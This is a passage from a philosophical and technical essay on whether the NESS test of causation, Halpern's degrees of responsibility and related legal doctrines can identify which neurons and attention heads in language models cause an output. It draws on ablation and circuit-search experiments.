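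In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer. This is nearly the opposite of the two-fires case, where saving the house requires preventing both fires, so the only minimal flipping set contains both. With two separate flipping sets, losing either one is enough to lose the output, which is more likely when the margin is small. In the nine-component vote, losing either of two separate groups of four removes the token. If four votes were enough to produce the token, a flipping set would need at least six members, and any two such sets would overlap.

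Yavuz found the same relationship with the margin. Separate flipping subsets existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the right answer led by less than 4 logits, but in only 4 of the 13 where it led by more. This evidence is tentative because Yavuz chose the cutoff of 4 after seeing results from one of the models.

The replacement values came from a question whose answer was "Simba", so patching removed support for "Scar" and also added support for "Simba". But values from an unrelated two-step question also reduced the lead by a median of 85 to 92 per cent, which suggests that lost support explains much of the effect.

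In a separate experiment on a smaller model, Yavuz set 12 neurons to zero and reduced the right answer's lead by 27 per cent on questions about capital cities. Replacing the same neurons' activations with their activations on other capital-city questions barely changed the lead, because the activations were nearly the same on every question.

Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, removed larger groups of components. Each component was a neuron or one channel of an attention head, and removing it meant setting it to zero at the position where the model predicts the next token. Oskin ranked the components by how much they directly contributed to the predicted token's logit, then removed them in order, starting with the largest contributor, until the prediction changed.

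Changing a prediction typically required removing its 13 strongest contributors in a model that Oskin trained with the GPT-2 small architecture, and between 6 and 34 in twelve models from other developers. So the typical prediction stayed the same after the removal of at least its five strongest contributors. Removing the same number of randomly chosen components rarely changed the prediction. In Oskin's model, the logit fell by only about half the sum of the removed contributions, which Oskin attributes to self-repair.

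### Groups that reproduce the answer alone

Oskin also ran the reverse experiment, which keeps a group of components, sets all the others at that position to zero and checks whether the model still predicts the same token. The search for such a group has three steps:

1. Start with the components whose removal changes the prediction.
2. If they don't reproduce the token, add the components that supply their inputs until the token returns.
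3. Discard members for as long as the token survives.

In Oskin's own model, the search typically ended with 8 of 46,080 components. Eight random components did not reproduce the token in any of the 115 predictions tested, and the eight largest contributors reproduced it in only 7 per cent. Across 18 models, the typical size of the final set ranged from 2 to 21 components. Among the twelve models from other developers, it ranged from 2 to 16, and it was 2 for the two largest models.

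These figures leave out predictions for which the search failed, and for the largest Qwen model the search succeeded on only 32 of 60. They also leave out predictions that the model would still make with every component at the position set to zero. The sizes are upper limits, since a better search might find smaller groups.

Groups of this kind need not be sufficient in Beckers's sense. One reason is that their components recalculate their outputs from what is left, so they may not have the actual values that Wright's test requires.

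The other reason is that setting everything else to zero removes the opposing components as well as the supporting ones. In a typical prediction by Oskin's own model, the contributions that lower the predicted token's score add up to 20 times the net contribution. If the net is 1, the supporting components add 21 and the opposing ones subtract 20. If each component can be either at its actual value or at zero, a sufficient set has to guarantee the output even when all the opposing components keep their actual values and all the supporting components outside the set are zero. To keep the total from going below zero, the set must provide at least 20 of the 21 units of support, or about 95 per cent.

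Oskin reports that reaching 90 per cent of the support typically takes 11,974 components. If we treat these typical figures as coming from one prediction, a sufficient set in this sense would need about 12,000 components or more, rather than eight. The same difference appeared in the earlier example with contributions of +1, +10 and −8, where the +1 was enough with the other two ablated but not with the −8 present.

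Which figure is more relevant depends on whether the opposition could realistically remain once the support was gone. Oskin doubts that the opposition represents a rival answer, and looked for components that specifically suppressed an alternative token but found none. Oskin thinks much of what a layer adds is routine work that the model does whatever token it is about to predict.

To test whether the small groups depended on setting the other components to zero, Oskin instead replaced those components with an estimate of their routine work. The typical group then had 18 components, compared with 16 when the same search used zeros. A small group can therefore also reproduce the token against a more natural background, but this result covers only one more setting of the other components.

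### More than one sufficient set

Oskin's search often found a different group when it started from random components. Where both searches succeeded, the two groups shared about 31 per cent of their combined members, and in a fifth of cases they shared none. Two separate groups that can each reproduce the token resemble the two fires much more closely than two separate flipping sets do, although Oskin tested each group with almost everything else set to zero.

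In very small networks, researchers can test every candidate circuit. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They ran each possible circuit by itself and found 85 that reproduced the behaviour perfectly. In a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

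These totals are probably higher than the number of real alternatives. Méloux and colleagues did not require the circuits to be minimal, so some may be a smaller circuit plus parts it doesn't need, like the pink ribbon added to the conditions for a fire. Their circuits also had to work on all the test inputs, whereas Wright's test concerns a single occasion.

Circuits with different connections may still produce an output in the same way. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* extracted 75 circuits from five language models for a simple copying task, in which the model must continue "A B C D … A B C" with "D", using tokens that ranged from rare to common. The circuits had different connections, even when the extraction was repeated with similar tokens. But connections found with one group of tokens also worked for the others, and in all but the smallest model a shared core achieved at least 99 per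 cent of the circuits' performance. Much of the variation therefore seems to come from arbitrary choices during the search.

Most search methods return a single circuit, so they give little idea of how many alternatives exist. In *Minimal Witness Reinforcement Learning*, Tsui, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained a program to look for a family of minimal circuits. The program proposes several sets at once, and training rewards a successful set only if no other successful set in the batch is identical to it or contained in it. Repeating a set or adding unnecessary members therefore brings no extra reward.

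They applied the program to the 476 attention heads and MLP blocks of Qwen3-1.7B, using questions from a multiple-choice exam. A set passed if the model's predictions stayed close to normal when every other component took its activation from another prompt in the same subject. The results for three of the subjects were:

| Circuits found | Typical circuit size | Components in at least one circuit | Components in every circuit |
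|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 55 | 189 | 7 |
| 10 | 67 | 230 | 15 |
| 8 | 49 | 136 | 10 |

If these were complete lists of minimal sufficient sets, the 7 components in the first row that belong to every circuit would be but-for causes, because every sufficient set would contain them. The other 182 would be NESS causes but not but-for causes. Of these results, this one most resembles a large vote.

The evidence is not yet strong enough to read the table that way. The experiment used one replacement prompt, and Tsui and colleagues report that a larger set could fail after a smaller set inside it had passed. This can't happen if the smaller set is truly sufficient, because a sufficient set must still pass when more components are given their actual values. The circuits also did much worse on new questions, averaging 0.38 across ten subjects on a scale where 0 means doing no better than replacing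 every component and 1 means behaving like the full model.

The lists are probably also incomplete, since the program found about two thirds of the minimal sets on logic problems with known answers. Finding more circuits could only reduce the number of components common to all circuits and increase the number that appear in at least one.

### The cost of searching subsets

Yavuz could test every subset of the 12 neurons because there are only 4,096, but each additional neuron doubles the number. Thirty neurons have more than a billion subsets, and the 476 components in Qwen3-1.7B have about 2 × 10^143. Testing only the pairs would take a feasible 113,050 runs but would miss any vote with a margin of two or more.

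Searches that use the network's structure are much faster. Oskin's search usually took a few dozen runs per prediction on 12-layer models. On a 24-layer model, however, it used up about ten times as many runs on a minority of predictions without producing a final answer.

Another approach is to remove a large group and split it into smaller groups only if the behaviour disappears. Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues (2026) tried this in *ApproxBrain* on a simulation of the neurons that control a fly's walking. In five of seven attempts, the method got down to the size of a known 148-neuron circuit, using 66 to 97 tests. That circuit suits the method because three of its neurons are individually necessary, so if removing a group stops the behaviour, the group usually contained one of them. In a vote among components, removing a large enough group always stops the behaviour, even though none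 of its members is individually necessary.

Searching would be unnecessary if contributions added up. A researcher could measure each component once and calculate the effect of any group. The smallest flipping set would consist of the largest contributors, taken in order until their total exceeded the margin. Yavuz's results suggest that this would work fairly well for a dozen neurons. Oskin's results suggest more caution, because removing a group reduced the logit by only half as much as its direct contributions implied.

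### From dozens of components to hundreds

Mueller wrote in 2024 that no one had yet observed simultaneous overdetermination in language models. Most of Yavuz's cases and Oskin's removals are now good evidence of it on a small scale, at least if the effect is defined as the model's choice between answers. The contributors still have individual effects on the logits, as Mueller expected.

None of these experiments shows a vote among hundreds of components. In the example with 300 equal voters, removing any 100 leaves the output unchanged. In Oskin's experiments, predictions typically changed after the loss of 6 to 34 components, because some contributed much more than others. Tsui and colleagues found circuits that together drew on as many as 230 components, but did not show that each component could make the difference to an answer.

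The case that many more components pass the NESS test rests on calculation. In the typical figures from Oskin's model, the supporting contributions total 21 times the net. The largest is less than 0.9 times the net, because otherwise it alone would reach 90 per cent of the net, which typically takes 53 components. If the contributions are additive and each can be at its actual value or zero, all the supporters that fail the NESS test together contribute less than the largest supporter. Those that pass must therefore provide more than 95 per cent of the support, which takes about 12,000 components or more. Strictly, this result applies to whether the token's score stays above a fixed threshold, since which token wins also depends on its rivals' scores.

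A researcher could test part of this claim without searching all the subsets by removing supporters until the network only just produces the token, then removing each remaining supporter by itself. Every component whose removal then stops the network from producing the token belongs to a flipping set that the experiment has demonstrated. Repeating this with different starting groups would show how many weak contributors can make the difference. For 300 components, each round would take at most a few hundred runs.

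## Is causal status for every contributor worth having?

Suppose someone ran the experiment of removing supporters until a token only just survives, and thousands of components turned out to make the difference in one group or another. It is fair to ask what such a list would be good for. The objection goes like this:

1. A good explanation of an output separates the components that mattered from those that didn't.
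2. The NESS test can count hundreds or thousands of components as causes of a single token.
3. A list that long separates very little.
4. So the test explains little about why the model produced the token.

The claim about numbers is largely right. The test excludes some components, such as a silent backup, a feature that was off, or a component of weight 1 alongside three components of weight 5. But in a large layer, almost every supporting component can pass. With the typical figures from Oskin's model, that means about 12,000 components or more if contributions simply add up.

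The but-for test also produces long lists of causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same complaint about it, since oxygen over England, timber in Scotland and Henry VIII's obesity were all probably necessary for the defeat of the Spanish Armada. In a network, every component whose removal changes the sum is a but-for cause of a token's exact score. A defender of the but-for test could reply that removing any item on its list would have changed the effect, which is true of none of the nine voters. That is a real advantage for someone who wants to change the outcome, but it matters much less to someone who wants to know how the outcome came about.

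### Causation and responsibility

Wright would deny that a test of causation has to separate what mattered from what didn't. Wright and Puppe observe that people use the word "cause" both to say that something contributed and to pick out one contributor as more significant than the others in a particular context. They would use it only in the first sense. Which contributors matter is a separate question that depends on why someone is asking.

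In law, a defendant who wrongfully caused an injury may still not be legally responsible for it. Wright and Puppe list three main reasons: the injury would almost certainly have happened anyway because of some other condition for which nobody was responsible, it happened only because of a highly unexpected later cause, or it did not come from the risk that made the conduct wrongful. They add that lawyers often confuse the first reason with the but-for test.

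In *June v. Union Carbide*, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit (2009) repeats an example from the Restatement. A hunter hands his loaded shotgun to a nine-year-old girl, who drops it and breaks her toe. Handing her the gun was negligent and caused the broken toe. But it was negligent because she might shoot someone, so the hunter isn't liable for the toe.

Wright (2021), in *Identifying and Assigning Liability Among Multiple Legally Responsible Causes*, also distinguishes legal responsibility from ultimate liability. A court therefore has several chances to shorten the list of causes. The list also starts shorter, because the court asks only about people who may have done something wrong. In the sewage case, the court had to consider twenty-six mill owners but had no reason to consider the slope of the creek bed.

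Wrongdoing doesn't apply to network components, so researchers can't use it to shorten the long list of causes, and they have no other ready-made way to do so. Wright's distinction between causation and responsibility defends the NESS test well as a test of causation, but researchers still have to decide what makes a component important.

### How the law treats trivial contributions

Under Section 36 of the Third Restatement, if someone's negligence made only a trivial contribution to one of several sufficient sets, the harm is outside the scope of that person's liability. The Tenth Circuit points out that the contribution is still a factual cause, and that the exemption never covers a but-for cause, however small.

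*Tort Law—The Wrongful Demise of But For Causation* (Weigand, 2019) describes the Restatement's illustration, in which a defendant negligently releases a little water that joins a large run-off from spring rain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the defendant releases 1 unit and damage begins at 1,000. If the rain supplies 999 units, the defendant's unit is a but-for cause and the exemption is unavailable. If the rain supplies 1,500, the damage would have happened anyway and the exemption could apply.

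In the second case, it isn't clear that the defendant needs the exemption. The rain was sufficient alone, so the extra unit is necessary only in a set that includes just part of the rain. Wright allows such sets, but Puppe doesn't. The Tenth Circuit found no guidance on this in the Restatement and declined to settle the question.

A researcher could copy the rule by first finding the causes and then leaving out those that contributed very little, unless removing one by itself changes the output. This is better than using a cutoff to decide what counts as a cause. But the size of a contribution has to be judged against the others. The comments to section 36 describe a contribution that "pales by comparison" with the rest of its set. The 300 voters contribute equally, so the exemption removes none of them, whereas a fixed cutoff at one per cent of the total would remove them all and leave the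 output with no causes.

Weigand, a practising lawyer, thinks the Restatement should never have counted such contributors as causes, rather than counting them and then exempting them. If seven polluters each discharge one unit and five units are enough to do harm, the Restatement's comments treat all seven as causes. Weigand objects that this makes people responsible for "individually insufficient, insubstantial, and unnecessary conduct". When several causes coincide, Weigand would require each defendant's conduct to be sufficient alone and substantial in itself. Two fires that meet would pass this test, but none of the seven polluters or nine voters would.

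Courts disagree on how far to extend causal status. The Tenth Circuit called causal sets a helpful innovation and explained how one source of asbestos could cause disease even if it was neither necessary nor sufficient alone. In *Doull v. Foster*, the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court (2021) kept the but-for test for most negligence cases and described causal sets as an optional aid to thinking that "does not change the standard of causation". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, when one cause was sufficient and others were neither sufficient nor necessary, courts always impose liability for the large cause but are inconsistent about the small ones.

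Much of Weigand's complaint concerns fairness to defendants, which isn't an issue for attention heads. The Massachusetts court also considered harms with several sufficient causes "exceedingly rare", which makes it reasonable to treat them as a narrow exception, but such effects may be common in a network. Weigand's observation that each of the seven polluters was neither sufficient nor necessary still applies to network components, as does the objection that calling all seven causes doesn't show how much any of them mattered.

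### Degrees of responsibility

One way to say how much each cause mattered is to give it a grade. Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a measure in 2004 that Halpern explains with the election Mr. B wins by eleven votes to none. A cause's *degree of responsibility* is

1/(N + 1),

where N is the smallest number of changes needed before the effect depends on that cause. Five of the other voters must switch sides before the result is 6–5 and each remaining vote for Mr. B is decisive. N is therefore 5, and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the result had been 6–5 from the start, N would be 0 and each winning voter would have a degree of 1. Anything that isn't a cause has a degree of 0.

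In the nine-component vote, three other components must be removed before the output depends on the candidate, so each component has a degree of 1/4. With 300 votes and 200 needed, 100 others must be removed first, so the degree is 1/101. For components in a single layer that are either on or ablated, N + 1 is the size of the smallest minimal flipping set containing the candidate.

These degrees don't add up to 1, so they are not shares. The nine components' degrees add up to 2¼, and those of the 300 voters to almost 3. The degrees also don't reflect the size of a contribution. In the earlier example with weights of 6, 5, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1 and a threshold of 11, the 6 has a degree of 1, while the 5 and each of the 1s have a degree of 1/2. The output depends on the 5 once one of the 1s is removed, and on each 1 once the 5 is removed.

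Halpern distinguishes responsibility from *blame*, which is roughly the degree of responsibility someone should expect to have, given what they know. In one example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner. Only one has live bullets, and none of them knows which. The marksman with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

The same averaging could help a researcher who is unsure of a threshold. The component of weight 1 alongside three components of weight 5 has a degree of 0 if the threshold is 10 and 1/2 if it is 11. If the two thresholds are equally likely, its expected degree is 1/4. This is more informative than reporting that the component might or might not be a cause, though the value now depends partly on the researcher's uncertainty and not only on the network.

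### Degrees of causation

Braham and van Hees build their measure on the NESS test. A contributor makes a *specific* contribution each time it is necessary for a set to be sufficient, and specific contributions don't come in degrees. Its *overall* contribution combines the specific ones, and can be larger or smaller than another contributor's. The measure they favour generalises the normalized Penrose–Banzhaf index of voting power. For a simple vote, one counts the sufficient sets in which each contributor is necessary, then divides by the total for all contributors so that the shares add up to 1.

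Allowing sets that are not minimal changes the result. In the committee where member 1 can pass a proposal alone and otherwise three of the other four must agree, counting only minimal sets ranked member 1 last. But member 1 is necessary in every set that contains member 1 and at most two others, and there are 1 + 4 + 6 = 11 of these. Each of the other members is necessary in only three sets. The shares are therefore 11/23 for member 1 and 3/23 for each of the others, which is much more sensible.

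The two measures give very different results:

| Case | Contributor | Degree of responsibility | Share of causation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election won 6–5 | Each winning vote | 1 | 1/6 |
| Election won 11–0 | Each vote | 1/6 | 1/11 |
| Nine votes, six needed | Each vote | 1/4 | 1/9 |
| 300 votes, 200 needed | Each vote | 1/101 | 1/300 |
| Weights 6, 5 and five 1s, 11 needed | The 6 | 1 | 33/69 |
| | The 5 | 1/2 | 31/69 |
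| | Each 1 | 1/2 | 1/69 |

Responsibility falls as the margin grows. When votes are equal, the share of causation doesn't depend on the margin, so each of nine components would get 1/9 whether the output needed six votes or all nine. In the last example, the measures rank the component with six votes first, but their results for a component with one vote differ widely. Depending on the measure, it is either level with the five-vote component or almost negligible beside it.

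In *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute*, Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025) treat this kind of disagreement as a reason to give up on degrees of causation. They describe at least seven approaches to measuring them. Two of the best known, which measure how close a cause comes to being necessary or sufficient for its effect, can rank the same causes in opposite orders. Oxygen was more nearly necessary for a forest fire than lightning was, since a careless smoker might have started the fire anyway. But lightning was more nearly sufficient, since forests are always full of oxygen and seldom burn. Baron and colleagues see no good reason to prefer any one measure.

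They also think nobody needs degrees of causation. Suppose two people each pour ten litres of toxic liquid towards a lake, but all but a drop of one person's liquid evaporates before reaching it. We could say that the other person was more of a cause of the pollution. We could equally say that the other person caused more of the pollution, in which case only the pollution comes in degrees.

Researchers already measure contributions to a network's output in logits or nats, so they can report that a head contributed 0.2 nats to a token's lead of 1.3 nats without deciding what percentage of a cause it was. Comparing the contribution with the lead shows whether the token would still have ranked first without the head. Chockler and Halpern's responsibility score of 1/4 is also useful if it is read as meaning that three other components must be removed before the outcome depends on this one. Researchers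 can use these numbers without treating any of them as the true degree of causation.

Grades also answer the objection only when contributors differ. The 6 gets a higher grade than the 1s, but all 300 equal voters get the same grade. Equal grades seem right to me there, because the voters all did the same thing, and an explanation that singled out a few would imply a difference that doesn't exist.

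### What is normal for a neuron?

Halpern restricts the contingencies that can establish causes, rather than grading the causes themselves. An earlier version of the Halpern–Pearl definition let a modeller dismiss some contingencies as far-fetched. Halpern argues that this cannot be enough, because two stories can have structural equations of the same form even though people judge their causes differently. No rule for dismissing contingencies as far-fetched can capture that difference unless it depends on what actually happened.

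Halpern instead allows only contingencies that are *more normal* than the actual situation. Suppose someone leaves work at 5:30 as usual and expects to be home at 6, but unusually bad traffic delays him until 6:10. He would have been on time if traffic had been lighter or if he had left at 5:20. Only lighter traffic would have been more normal, so the traffic caused the delay and his departure time didn't. Halpern takes the idea from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller, who observed that people imagine undoing an event by changing what was exceptional about it, not what was routine.

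For an activation, "normal" could mean common. Many features are off on most inputs, so switching one off makes the situation more normal. A head that adds about the same amount on every input is like the oxygen in a forest, and removing it makes the situation less normal. Suppose that three of the nine voters vote for the token on every input and the other six rarely do. Contingencies that silence any of the three are then inadmissible, so those three voters drop out of the list of causes. The other six remain, because silencing any four of them leaves only five votes.

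Ranking contributors by normality is a useful way to shorten the list, but the ranking depends on which inputs one compares. Yavuz found neurons with nearly the same activations on every question about capital cities. Those activations are normal for such questions but may be quite unusual for ordinary text. Choosing the inputs to compare is much like choosing a baseline value, so the researcher still has to make that choice. Activations that are each common can also form a combination that never occurs, as with the two neurons whose values always lie on a circle.

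People also use "normal" to mean working properly. Faulty brakes are abnormal even in a fleet where most brakes are faulty, because brakes are supposed to stop a car. Nobody assigned a function like this to any particular neuron. Researchers do call some attention heads name movers, but they inferred that function from what the heads cause, so using it to decide what the heads cause would be circular.

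### The group as the cause

Perhaps the list is too long because it names individuals at all. Baron and colleagues describe a view like this from the philosopher Alex Kaiserman. If Bob and Alice surround a tree, neither of them surrounds it individually. In the same way, several events can cause something collectively, and calling one of them "a cause" only means that it belongs to the group that did. It makes no sense to say that Alice surrounded the tree more than Bob did, although she may have contributed more to surrounding it.

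The collective reading of "x and y caused z" is an attractive way to describe nine components that produce a token together. It is also close to Weigand's suggestion that courts deal with unusual cases by treating defendants who acted in concert as a unit. But Baron and colleagues set aside overdetermination when they explain this reading, and the cases here are overdetermined. If the output needed six votes and nine components voted, it is unclear which group caused it.

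Any six of the nine contributors would have been enough, so the obvious choice of all nine as the cause includes three that the output didn't need. If the cause must be a group with no unnecessary members, there are 84 candidates. Under Halpern's 2015 definition, the causes are also groups, but they are the 126 groups of four whose removal would have changed the output. With 300 votes and 200 needed, the corresponding groups have 101 members each. Treating "the group" as the cause may therefore replace a list of 300 individuals with an astronomically long list of groups.

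Michael Strevens, a philosopher of science, offers a better way to avoid naming individual components. On his account of explanation, we start with facts that causally guarantee an event, then remove as much detail as we can while still guaranteeing it. The facts that remain are the ones that made a difference. In the vote, we can drop three of the nine votes, and we don't need to specify which six remain. We can say only that at least six of the nine components voted for the token.

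That explanation is short and probably the best one available. It gives the number of votes and leaves out who cast them, which didn't matter. It is compatible with the NESS verdicts, because each voter is a cause by helping to make it true that at least six voted. The objection is right that a list of 300 names is a poor explanation, but wrong that a test of causation should supply the explanation by itself.

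An explanation needs more detail when components contribute different amounts. Suppose an output needs 11 units of support and its components contribute 6, 5, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1. The shortest accurate explanation is that the 6 was active along with either the 5 or all five of the 1s. Thousands of varied contributions might have no comparably short description unless researchers can sort them into a few kinds with similar functions.

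### What a NESS verdict lets a researcher do

Ablating a NESS cause does not necessarily change the output. Each of the 300 voters is a cause, yet the token stays the same if any hundred are removed.

If components are in a single layer and are either on or ablated, any component that passes the NESS test belongs to some minimal flipping set. Causal status alone doesn't identify that set or its size. A small flipping set is much more useful than a complete list of causes to someone who wants to stop a model producing an output.

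For someone who wants to make a model smaller, the NESS verdict is a reason not to add up the results of removing components one at a time. Any one of the nine voters can be removed without changing the outcome, but removing any four together changes it.

Even removing a group of components may not be enough when components respond to one another. In the earlier anti-erasure case, the output disappears only if the researcher removes the component that adds 10 and also holds the opposing neuron at its old value.

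A component that fails the test isn't necessarily safe to delete either. A silent backup fails it, but the model depends on that backup once the main head is removed. Wright's test also covers only a single occasion, so a component that is idle on one input may be essential on the next.
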